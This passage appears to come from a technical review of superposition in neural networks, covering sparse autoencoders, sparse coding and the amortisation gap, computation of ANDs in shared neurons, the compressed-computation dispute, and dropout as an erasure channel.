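Below the critical width, the trained models represented some features with directions of nearly equal length and barely represented the rest, even though all the features were equally common and important. They always represented more than m features, and the ratio of represented features to m was highest near the critical width. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the error in a narrow model, which leaves out most features anyway. In a wide model it nearly quadruples the error, because there are twice as many features to misread and twice as much interference on each. When some features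 were more common than others, the models represented the common ones first, needed more neurons to represent all the features, and had a lower error overall.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody can list a language model's features and compare their number with the number of neurons, so the evidence for superposition in language models is indirect. For example, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* recounts a finding that the word vector for "tie" is close to a sum of several more basic directions, the strongest of which are near words for clothing and words for competition records. Sparse autoencoders also find many interpretable directions in language models, but they are designed to look for sparse sums of directions.

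According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) used interference to predict how a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as the model becomes wider. They argued that if features spread roughly evenly over all directions in a model of width m, their squared overlaps average 1/m, so the loss from interference should also fall as 1/m. The loss in their toy model fell this way when the model represented all its features. They then compared open-weight language models of different widths and found that the part of the loss that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width would divide this part of the loss by 1.88, where the theory predicts 2.

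The agreement is close, although the predicted exponent of exactly 1 is more than two of the stated uncertainties from the measured value. The prediction also depends on how steeply activation probability falls from common features to rare ones. If the i-th most common feature activates with probability proportional to i^(−α), and α is large enough, the toy model's exponent approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1. Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and measured an α near 1 for token frequencies, which is in the range where their toy model gives an exponent near 1.

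None of this establishes that interference causes the loss to fall, since another mechanism could produce an exponent close to 1. Tokens are easy to count, but a language model presumably represents many other properties of a text, whose frequencies nobody knows. The geometric measurements cover only the model's final matrix, which turns activity into predictions of the next token. Wider models are usually deeper too, so comparing models does not isolate the effect of width. The toy model minimises squared error in reconstructing its input, while a language model minimises a different loss in predicting text.

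A stronger test would be to vary the supposed cause by training models that differ only in width, or in how often certain features occur, and measuring the interference between feature directions in each. If superposition explains the scaling, the measured interference should predict how much the loss changes, including for individual features that become rarer or more common.

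## Recovering features by sparse coding

To use sparse optimisation on a trained network, an analyst has to estimate the dictionary and the feature values together from the network's activity alone. The usual method derives from a model of the visual cortex.

### Learning a dictionary from images

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that can reproduce any small patch of a natural image with only a few patterns active at a time. If x is the patch, d₁ to dₙ are the patterns and z₁ to zₙ are their coefficients, the usual modern form of their objective is to minimise

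‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|),

summed over many patches. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error the model accepts in exchange for smaller coefficients.

Suppose there is only one pattern, of length 1, and a patch equals c times that pattern. With the penalty, the best coefficient is c − λ/2 if c is above λ/2, and zero if c is between 0 and λ/2. If λ = 0.2, a coefficient that should be 1 becomes 0.9, and one that should be between 0 and 0.1 becomes zero. The penalty therefore removes small coefficients, as intended, but also shrinks large ones.

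Learning alternates between two steps. With the patterns fixed, the model searches for the best coefficients for each patch. It then fixes the coefficients and adjusts the patterns to reduce the reconstruction error, keeping each pattern's length at 1. Without this constraint, the model could double every pattern and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

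The patterns that Olshausen and Field's model learned look like short pieces of edges. Each covers a small part of the patch and has its own orientation and scale, much like the patterns of light and dark that drive simple cells in V1. Only a few such pieces are needed to describe a contour in an image. The result shows that a preference for sparse codes is enough to produce filters like those of simple cells. It does not show that V1 maximises sparseness, and the ferret recordings described earlier suggest that it does not.

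### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

To look for features in a network, we can replace the image patch x with a layer's activity h. The computation is hard to scale, because sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input and a language model produces a new activity vector for every token.

An SAE replaces this search with a formula. Its encoder computes all the latents in one pass,

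z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ),

and its decoder adds up the dictionary directions, which are the columns of W_d, to give the reconstruction

ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the same kind of objective as before, the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The SAE keeps the dictionary, the weighted sum and the penalty from the older method, and changes only how the coefficients are found. Statisticians call this approach amortised inference, because the work of solving many similar problems goes into training one function that solves them all. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding.

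Several later designs avoid shrinking the large coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero only if it falls below a threshold.

### What a single pass cannot do

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an encoder produces and the best sparse code for the same input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE always has this gap if there are more features than neurons and two or more features can be active together, even when sparse optimisation would recover every feature.

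The three colours in two neurons show why. Suppose a latent should measure the amount of red. Its value must not change when green is added to red, so its encoder weights must give zero for green, and likewise for blue. But the red direction is the negative of green plus blue, so any weights that meet both conditions also give zero for red. Sparse optimisation with non-negative values, by contrast, recovers every pair of colours correctly.

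The general proof has the same structure. If each latent must be correct both when its feature is active alone and when any other feature is also active, it must be unaffected by every other feature. This requires n independent readings, but m neurons provide only m.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is on ordinary data. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier results showing that a single pass can identify the active features of most inputs if the encoder starts close enough to the true dictionary. They therefore measured the gap on artificial data, mostly with 16 features, eight neurons and three features active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, the correlation between recovered and true coefficients was more than 10 percent higher for iterative sparse coding than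 for the SAE. Sparse coding also found the directions about 10 percent more accurately. Its advantage was smaller when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language.

They then trained three kinds of encoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each had a dictionary of 16,896 latents. To score interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent from the tokens that activated it most, and another copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate it.

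| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear step and a ReLU (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The extra hidden layer improved every measure in the table. But iterative sparse coding, which should narrow the gap the most, had the highest error and was no more interpretable than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to its training, which they had not optimised for this scale. That may be right, but it means the experiment doesn't establish that better inference makes latents more interpretable.

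One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that a powerful one might extract properties the network never uses, because the next layer reads the activity with a single set of weighted sums. O'Neill and colleagues consider a weak encoder too restrictive, since the activity is the product of many layers of computation. Their interpretability score cannot settle the question, because it measures how well someone can describe a latent, not whether the network uses it.

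### When the true directions can be found

A dictionary can reconstruct activity well without containing the network's actual features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) sets out a programme for identifying those features from activity. It requires a reason to expect activity to be a linear sum of features, a method for recovering the features from that sum, and a test of the recovered features.

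The process that turns objects into an image is nonlinear, and so is the network, so the assumption of linearity has to be justified. Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) about networks trained to classify. According to the theorem, the network's activity is a linear function of the hidden variables that generate the data if those variables cluster by class on a sphere and training finds the best possible solution. The theorem also assumes that there are as many neurons as hidden variables, which excludes the case of more features than neurons, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge.

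They also give some direct evidence. They ran an image network on pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball, and found that the activity vectors for the first two pictures added up to something close to the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the agreement was significantly better than the similarity between the two separate pictures would explain. Adding the images pixel by pixel gave no significant agreement.

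If a layer's activity is a weighted sum of feature directions, sparsity can reveal those directions. Suppose a layer of two neurons has two features whose directions are at right angles. If both features are always active, with normally distributed values of equal variance, the activity forms a round cloud, and any other pair of perpendicular axes fits it equally well. If both are rarely active, most of the nonzero activity lies along two lines, which are the feature directions. A third rare feature adds a third line in the same plane, so sparse coding can find more directions than there are neurons.

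Klindt and colleagues cite Hillar and Sommer (2015), among others, for theorems that make this precise. The main conditions are:

- At most k features are active on any input, and the activity is exactly their weighted sum.
- Two different sets of feature values, each with at most k active features, never produce the same activity.
- The data include enough inputs with enough different combinations of active features.

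Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the activity with at most k active latents must then match the true one, except for the order and scale of its directions. The third condition matters because two features that always occurred together in the same proportion would appear in the activity only as their combined direction.

Even when these conditions hold, training may not find the solution. With a fixed dictionary, every local minimum of the penalised objective is also a global minimum, but a joint search over directions and coefficients can get stuck in a worse one. An analyst also has to guess the size of the dictionary. According to Klindt and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs do not always extract the same features. Klindt and colleagues suspect that the SAEs' limited inference is the cause, but the same inconsistency would appear if real activity violated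 the conditions.

The features recovered from a real network can't be compared with the true ones, so the last part of the programme tests whether they are interpretable instead. This assumes that a true feature is easier to understand than a mixture. In the word intrusion task, for example, people see the words that most strongly activate a latent, plus one that doesn't belong, and have to pick out the intruder, such as "elephant" in "one, two, three, elephant". In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, accuracy was 92 percent with sparse coding of word vectors and 46 percent with a dense method.

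The intruder isn't always clear. In "apple, orange, android", it is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if the topic is operating systems. A larger problem is that a latent can be easy to understand without being one of the network's features.

### How sparse the code should be

A larger dictionary usually lets an SAE reconstruct activity with fewer active latents. At the extreme, the dictionary could have one latent for every activity vector in the data, which would be a local code and explain nothing. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose choosing the sparsity that gives the shortest description of the activity, in bits.

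Suppose that a sender wants to transmit a layer's activity to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to give its position in the list and its value. With k active latents out of L, and B bits for each value, the description takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ L)

bits. A larger dictionary reduces k but makes each position longer to specify. For one SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7-bit values, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376. At the sparse extreme, with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, it gives about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits where their formula adds them.)

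The comparison with the dense code favours the SAE, which is allowed more error. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance, while the dense code preserves nearly all of it. By rate-distortion theory, a dense code that also left 7 percent of the variance unexplained would need at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits, per dimension, which makes about 1,470 bits in total. Both this figure and the SAE's 1,405 bits are upper limits, so they don't show that the sparse description is shorter.

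The criterion is more convincing as a way to choose between SAEs with the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments and blurry patterns, while very wide ones with few active latents learned almost complete digits. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

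Counting bits can also help avoid splitting an SAE's features unnecessarily. Suppose that two unrelated features, A and B, are each active on 10 percent of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each, or it could have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version has fewer active latents on average (0.19 instead of 0.20), so it scores better if we count active latents. But stating which latents are active takes 0.954 bits with three latents and 0.938 with two, so the two-latent version scores better if we count bits. If A and B occurred together on 8 percent of inputs, the three-latent version would take only 0.685 bits, so adding a latent for the combination would shorten the description.

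Hierarchies create a similar conflict. If 20 percent of inputs mention an animal, and half of those a bird, the sparsest dictionary has one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Encoding whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes slightly fewer bits (0.92 instead of 0.94), but more latents are active.

### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses entropy for a different purpose, to estimate how many features a layer represents. After training an SAE, one calculates pᵢ, the share of the total activation that latent i contributes over many inputs. The number of effective features is

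F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four latents contribute equally, F is 4. If one contributes 70 percent and the other three 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. The ratio F/m is the proposed measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

In a test on 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, F calculated from SAE latents had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' known weights. The measure also behaved plausibly in other small networks:

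- Two networks that reversed or sorted short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features. When the researchers compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and F/m did not rise above 1. This fits the theory that sharing needs rare features, because every position in a sequence matters on every input.
- A network learning addition modulo 53 first memorised its examples and later found the general rule. F fell sharply at that point.
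- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, reduced F by up to half.

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If so, training on such examples should reduce superposition. But the effect on F depended on the task and the network. Adversarial training increased F with two classes, at most doubling it, and reduced F by up to 60 percent with ten classes. It tended to increase F in wider networks. If F measures superposition correctly, superposition is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of vulnerability.

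It may not do so in absolute terms. For one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions, the paper gives F as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, so F/m is either 11 or 20. F also depends on the SAE. In one experiment with a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* therefore recommends using F only to compare networks under identical settings.

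A deeper problem is that F need not be the smallest number of neurons that can hold the features without interference. Suppose each neuron in a layer represents one quantity that is equally often positive and negative. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two for each neuron, one for positive values and one for negative. F is then twice the number of neurons, even though there is no superposition.

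### Latents that are active much of the time

Pairs of this kind are common in real SAEs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in the language model Gemma 2 2B. If all features were rare, such latents would have to be accidents of training. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights, so the two together covered one line through the space.

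In the toy model, the two directions in an antipodal pair represent unrelated features. A pair of dense latents more likely represents a single signed quantity. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases from the directions alone and has to look at what activates each latent.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the SAE or from the network. They removed from the network's activity all the directions spanned by one SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and dense latents persisted with longer training. Dense latents therefore come from a particular part of the network's activity, although the experiment doesn't establish that each one has a meaning of its own.

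Other experiments suggest a meaning for many dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. A model always needs this information, for example to predict when a sentence will end, so there is no reason for these latents to be active only rarely. Near the output, other dense latents raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these had a density of 16 percent, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Others distinguish parts of speech or follow the first principal component of the activity, the direction in which it varies most.

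A less obvious group of dense latents lies in directions that have almost no direct effect on the next-token prediction. Only 0.4 percent of all latents in one late layer were aligned with these directions, but they made up 40 percent of the layer's dense latents. At least one pair seems to control how confident the prediction is. Before the final step, the model rescales its activity to a standard length, so a large value in a direction that barely affects the output shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed this pair's contribution, the predictions became more certain. The effect was much weaker when they held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the pair acts through the rescaling.

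Some latents appear to change meaning with the text, and these are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a fixed dictionary. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activity towards one latent of a pair while the model continued a text, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. With examples from the same text, the judgement was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases for the pairs that worked best, compared with 53 to 80 percent with examples from other texts. The simpler explanation is that these latents mark whichever topic is current, though they might have a constant meaning too abstract to describe.

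These findings are consistent with the view that most features are rare, but they mean that a layer's activity also contains a smaller set of quantities that are present much of the time. A sparsity penalty is badly suited to those quantities because it penalizes every activation, even if the quantity is always useful.

### Near-random dictionaries

A more serious challenge concerns the tests researchers use to judge SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) restricted SAE training so that the directions barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which measure, for example, how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active, or how the output changes when someone edits the activity along its direction.

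A random dictionary is unlikely to contain the true features by chance. Among 16,896 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have an overlap of only about 0.14 with it. More likely, the tests are too easy. For instance, the current word strongly influences activity, so latents along many different directions might respond to sets of tokens that are simple to describe.

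This undermines the last part of Klindt and colleagues' programme. If directions close to random can receive high interpretability scores, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

One reply, suggested by earlier work, is that the fault lies with SAEs and their evaluations rather than with sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues found that the choice of method made a measurable difference on artificial data, where they could compare the learned directions with the true ones. Better inference might therefore separate trained dictionaries from near-random ones in language models too. But the one iterative method they tried on GPT-2 scored no better than an ordinary SAE, so this remains a conjecture.

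Shi and colleagues argue more modestly that latents can be useful for detecting a concept or steering a model in particular settings, whether or not they match the network's true features. However, to credit that usefulness to the learned directions, a researcher would need to run the same application with a near-random dictionary. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment is more persuasive than a score alone because it included a similar control, in which removing an equal number of other directions left the dense latents in place.

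## Computing with shared neurons

The storage limits above concern features that a decoder reads back unchanged. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a question in French" from "French" and "question". If each feature is either on (1) or off (0), the new feature is the logical AND of the two, which is 1 only when both are 1.

A weighted sum of two binary inputs cannot compute their AND, even with a constant added. The input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the corresponding outputs would also have equal totals. For an AND, those totals are 1 and 0. A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with one neuron per AND, the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Computing a feature requires a nonlinear step, which only neurons provide, in addition to the direction needed to store it.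 A layer that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons performs computation in superposition.

### All pairwise ANDs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how the same neurons can compute the ANDs of many pairs of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of inputs A and B, a decoder averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

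Suppose that there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then connect to both A and B. If three inputs are active, the average reading for "A and B" depends on which three they are:

| Active inputs | Average reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.1 |
| A, C and D | 0.2 |
| C, D and E | 0.03 |

In the first case, all 100 shared neurons have a value of at least 1, and the 10% that also connect to C have a value of 2. In the second case, a shared neuron responds only if it connects to C or D. A threshold of 1/2 separates the first case from the other two. The reading in the second case would typically fall between 0.16 and 0.24, depending on the random connections. A few of the many combinations will deviate far more, so guaranteeing the correct result for every combination requires larger groups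 of shared neurons.

The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron. Every neuron is highly polysemantic, since it connects to about 100 inputs and helps compute about 5,000 ANDs. The code is still sparse, because only about 3 percent of neurons are active when three inputs are active.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs, a layer can represent all the pairwise ANDs to within ε using on the order of log⁸(n)/ε² neurons, where n is the number of inputs. This grows more slowly than any power of n, but it is of little use at realistic sizes. For 1,000 inputs, log⁸(n) is about 5 million with natural logarithms, ten times the number of neurons needed to give each pair its own. The constant factor is unknown, and Shi and colleagues caution that using the result to estimate resources requires a separate analysis for finite widths.

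If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron also picks up interference from reading them, and the width rises to order √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the looser figure of n^(2/3). For circuits with many layers, Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers between the computing layers, and the width is of order n^(2/3)k² for k active features.

They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable without training. For inputs A and B, the decoder adds the responses of neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign and subtracts the responses of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only A is active, the two groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both inputs are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With normally distributed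 weights of standard deviation 1 and no other active inputs, the average response is then 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second.

Finding an AND in a layer with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it, and even weaker evidence that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about the features that SAEs find.

### How many computed features fit

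Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how wide a layer must be to perform any task from a large family, given suitable weights for that task. In one such family, each task is to compute a fixed number of pairwise ANDs in a particular order. In a simpler one, each task is to rearrange n on-off features in a particular way.

There are n! rearrangements, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂(n/e). A layer of 4,096 neurons that reads from another of the same width has 4,096² weights. At 8 bits each, they contain 134 million bits, which is enough to specify any rearrangement of at most about 6.3 million features. In general, with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, m neurons support at most on the order of

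m² / log m

computed features. The same argument gives this limit for ordered lists of ANDs.

By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if the number of active features and the permitted error stay fixed. In the earlier example with linear probes, a layer 50% wider could store a thousand times as many features, but the limit on how many it can compute would rise by a factor of only about 2.2.

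The bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify a task, not from the difficulty of the computation. Rearranging features therefore has the same limit as computing ANDs, even though it requires no nonlinear step. The comparison with storage is somewhat uneven, because the exponential figure does not include the weights of the probes that read the stored features.

A single fixed task can need far fewer neurons. For example, Hänni and colleagues compute every pairwise AND, roughly n²/2 outputs, with about √n neurons, well below what the bound would require for an arbitrary ordered list of that length. Adler and Shavit obtain weaker bounds when the order of the outputs is free. A trained language model has to implement only one mapping from old features to new ones, and the bound doesn't limit it directly if that mapping has regularities. The bound does apply to a claim that one architecture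 could learn any such mapping.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. For any list of n′ ANDs with at most two active inputs, on the order of √n′ × log n′ neurons are enough to compute every AND exactly. But allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by on the order of k × 2ᵏ × log n. For ten active inputs, k × 2ᵏ alone is 10,240, so the construction is of little use for understanding layers with dozens of active features.

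### Feature channel coding

Part of that construction gives each output feature its own set of neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call this scheme "feature channel coding" and propose that trained networks use it.

In one example, neurons 4 and 10 compute the feature "x₃ and x₆". Both inputs have a weight of 1 to these two neurons and 0 to all others. With a bias of −1, the two neurons become active only if x₃ and x₆ are both active. Each of the two neurons performs the whole computation, so a decoder can average their results.

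Features can share neurons. Suppose that "x₂ and x₄" uses neurons 4 and 7, and another AND, which has x₃ as an input, uses neurons 4 and 10. If x₂ and x₃ are active, neuron 4 receives 1 from each and becomes active, although neither AND is true. Neurons 7 and 10 stay inactive, so the average over each set is 1/2 instead of 0. If each set had ten neurons and the two sets shared one, the error would be 1/10. A set must therefore be large enough that one shared neuron has little effect, but small enough that two sets rarely share many. In Adler and Shavit's construction, each set contains on the order of log n neurons.

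Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each input, and compute the AND of two inputs with the neurons their sets share. Adler and Shavit recommend assigning sets to outputs when each input affects few outputs, and to inputs when each input affects many. If sets were assigned to outputs, an input that affected thousands of outputs would need connections to all of their sets, and it would disturb other computations in most of the layer.

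Adler and colleagues looked for such codes by training small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on logical formulas and classifying each weight as positive, negative or near zero. The patterns predicted by feature channel coding appeared much more often than expected by chance, and formed gradually during training. In some networks, the researchers could reconstruct the whole formula from the weights without running the network. Accuracy broke down for longer formulas once there was no room for the necessary sets. The conditions were favourable because the inputs were known on-off variables. The work on deeper networks is preliminary.

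### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a network with 50 ReLU neurons that was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to have learned computation in superposition, which means computing more functions than it had neurons.

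The setup contained a second task, however. The network first represented the inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them around the neurons to the output. Because of the overlap, each output received small amounts of the other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the task was equivalent to training the 50 neurons to produce

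ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the mixing. Neurons can reduce the error on the second term without computing any additional ReLU functions.

They found that the advantage over the simple solution disappeared when they removed M, and also when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Shi and colleagues note that these curves came from single runs and that the network's full mechanism remains unexplained. Still, removing the supposed cause removed the effect, which is good evidence that the original result did not demonstrate computation in superposition.

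### What a different loss function produced

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the problem in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim was also an author of the two earlier papers.) They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly the ReLU of each input. Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02 and, when active, took a random value between −1 and 1.

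When they trained the network to minimise the squared error, it computed half of the functions and ignored the others. They then minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one of ten outputs or an error of 0.4 on each of the ten. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so minimising the squared error favours concentrating the error on one output. The sums of fourth powers are 1 and about 0.26, so minimising the fourth power favours spreading it.

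With the fourth power, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half of them. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similar result.

The trained network assigns each feature a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to its own neurons average 0.34, while those to the other neurons average −0.02. Because the neurons have no bias, a negative input to a feature makes most neurons outside that feature's set very slightly active. Counting every nonzero neuron would therefore make the code look much denser than the sets, each of which contains about 11 percent of the layer.

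The researchers used a transplant test to check whether these sets identify the features. They placed the activity that one feature produced on its own set of neurons onto another feature's set of the same size. For every such pair, the second feature's output was then the strongest. The output therefore depends much more on which neurons are active than on exactly how active they are.

They also rebuilt the network from the sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Artificial sets of five neurons, arranged to overlap as little as possible, gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss. Without this arrangement, the figure was 1.67 to 1.90. Keeping overlaps small seems to matter more than using the particular sets that training finds.

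The network is still only approximately correct. Shi and colleagues report that its outputs are systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Shrinking the outputs limits the errors that active features cause in the outputs of inactive ones.

In experiments with 400 small networks, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, also found that the loss function had a large effect. The interference in the best linear readout was almost exactly the theoretical minimum with a fourth-power loss, but 19 to 32 times as high with squared error. Random codes also come very close to this minimum, so reaching it does not show that training found a special arrangement.

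### How many neurons should serve each feature?

These constructions and the July 2026 network favour a sparse assignment, in which each feature uses several neurons but only a small part of the layer. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found the opposite in networks trained on the pairwise-AND task, where every neuron read every input and contributed to every output. Those networks had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons to compute the 4,950 ANDs.

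Each neuron had just two different input weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups respond as follows:

| Weights from A and B | Neither active | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
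| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but the decoder reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons in each group. Networks still used this dense solution when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own.

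Newgas attributes this partly to averaging. A dense code makes each neuron noisier but lets every neuron contribute to every AND. An approximate calculation gives the variance of a reading as of order k²/m for the dense code and k/(√m log² n) for the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, so the dense code has lower variance when few inputs are active. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights during training, also favours spreading a computation across many weights. Ten weights of 0.1 have the same sum as one weight of 1 but receive a tenth of the penalty.

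The comparison with the sparse construction is less informative than it seems, because the construction isn't sparse at this size. Its connection probability is log²(n)/√m, which is 0.67 for n = 100 inputs and m = 1,000 neurons, using natural logarithms. It becomes sparse only in much wider layers, and these experiments don't show that training would produce something different there.

The two trained codes could also differ because of how many outputs use each input. Each input affects one output in the July 2026 network and 99 in Newgas's task, far above the point where Adler and Shavit would stop giving each output its own set of neurons. If so, features with more uses should be spread across more neurons. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of uses while keeping the rest of the task fixed.

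For large models, the typical size of a feature's set of neurons is unknown. The sparse probes described earlier measure how many neurons are enough to detect a feature, not how many take part in computing it. In the small networks, each feature had its own input, so the researchers could read its set from the weights. In a transformer, the neurons read from a residual stream in which the features' directions are unknown and probably overlap. An error in estimating a feature's direction would change which neurons seem to belong to its set.

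## Noise, redundancy and error correction

The trained networks in the previous section used several neurons for each feature, so losing one neuron would damage a feature without destroying it. Marshall and Kirchner see this protection against noise as a reason for neurons to be polysemantic. Their example of noise is dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training.

### Dropout as an erasure channel

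An erasure channel delivers each symbol either intact or as a mark meaning "lost". If it loses each symbol with probability D, its capacity is 1 − D times that of a noiseless channel. Dropout works in almost the same way, but the next layer receives a zero instead of a mark, so a dropped value is indistinguishable from the output of a silent neuron.

Dropout sets lost values to zero, whereas an erasure channel marks them as lost. Marshall and Kirchner prove that this makes little difference if the neurons are precise. A code can leave the value zero unused, so that every zero marks a loss. An 8-bit neuron then has 255 usable values instead of 256. With D = 0.2, it can carry at least 0.8 × log₂ 255 ≈ 6.395 bits, and the erasure channel's limit is 6.4. Dropout can't exceed that limit, because a receiver could reproduce its output by replacing the erasure channel's marks with zeros. The difference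 is larger for on-off neurons, since a code that never uses zero has only one value left. The standard formula for such a channel gives 0.62 bits per neuron instead of 0.8.

Now suppose that information has to pass through N layers, each with dropout. If each neuron simply passes its value to one neuron in the next layer, the value arrives only if it survives every time. The remaining capacity is

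C(1 − D)ᴺ,

where C is the capacity without dropout. With D = 0.2 and N = 10, this is 0.11C. If 1,000 neurons can hold 8,000 bits, about 860 bits arrive.

Alternatively, the first layer could encode a message of at most 6,400 bits and use the rest of its capacity for redundancy. The next layer reconstructs the whole message from the neurons that survived and encodes it again before the next dropout. Losses then don't accumulate, and the capacity is

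C(1 − D),

or 0.8C, however many layers there are. After twenty layers, the first method would leave about 90 bits and the second still 6,400. The advantage comes from repairing the message at every layer. If only the last layer corrected errors, it could reliably recover no more than the 11 percent that arrives after ten layers, even with an ideal code.

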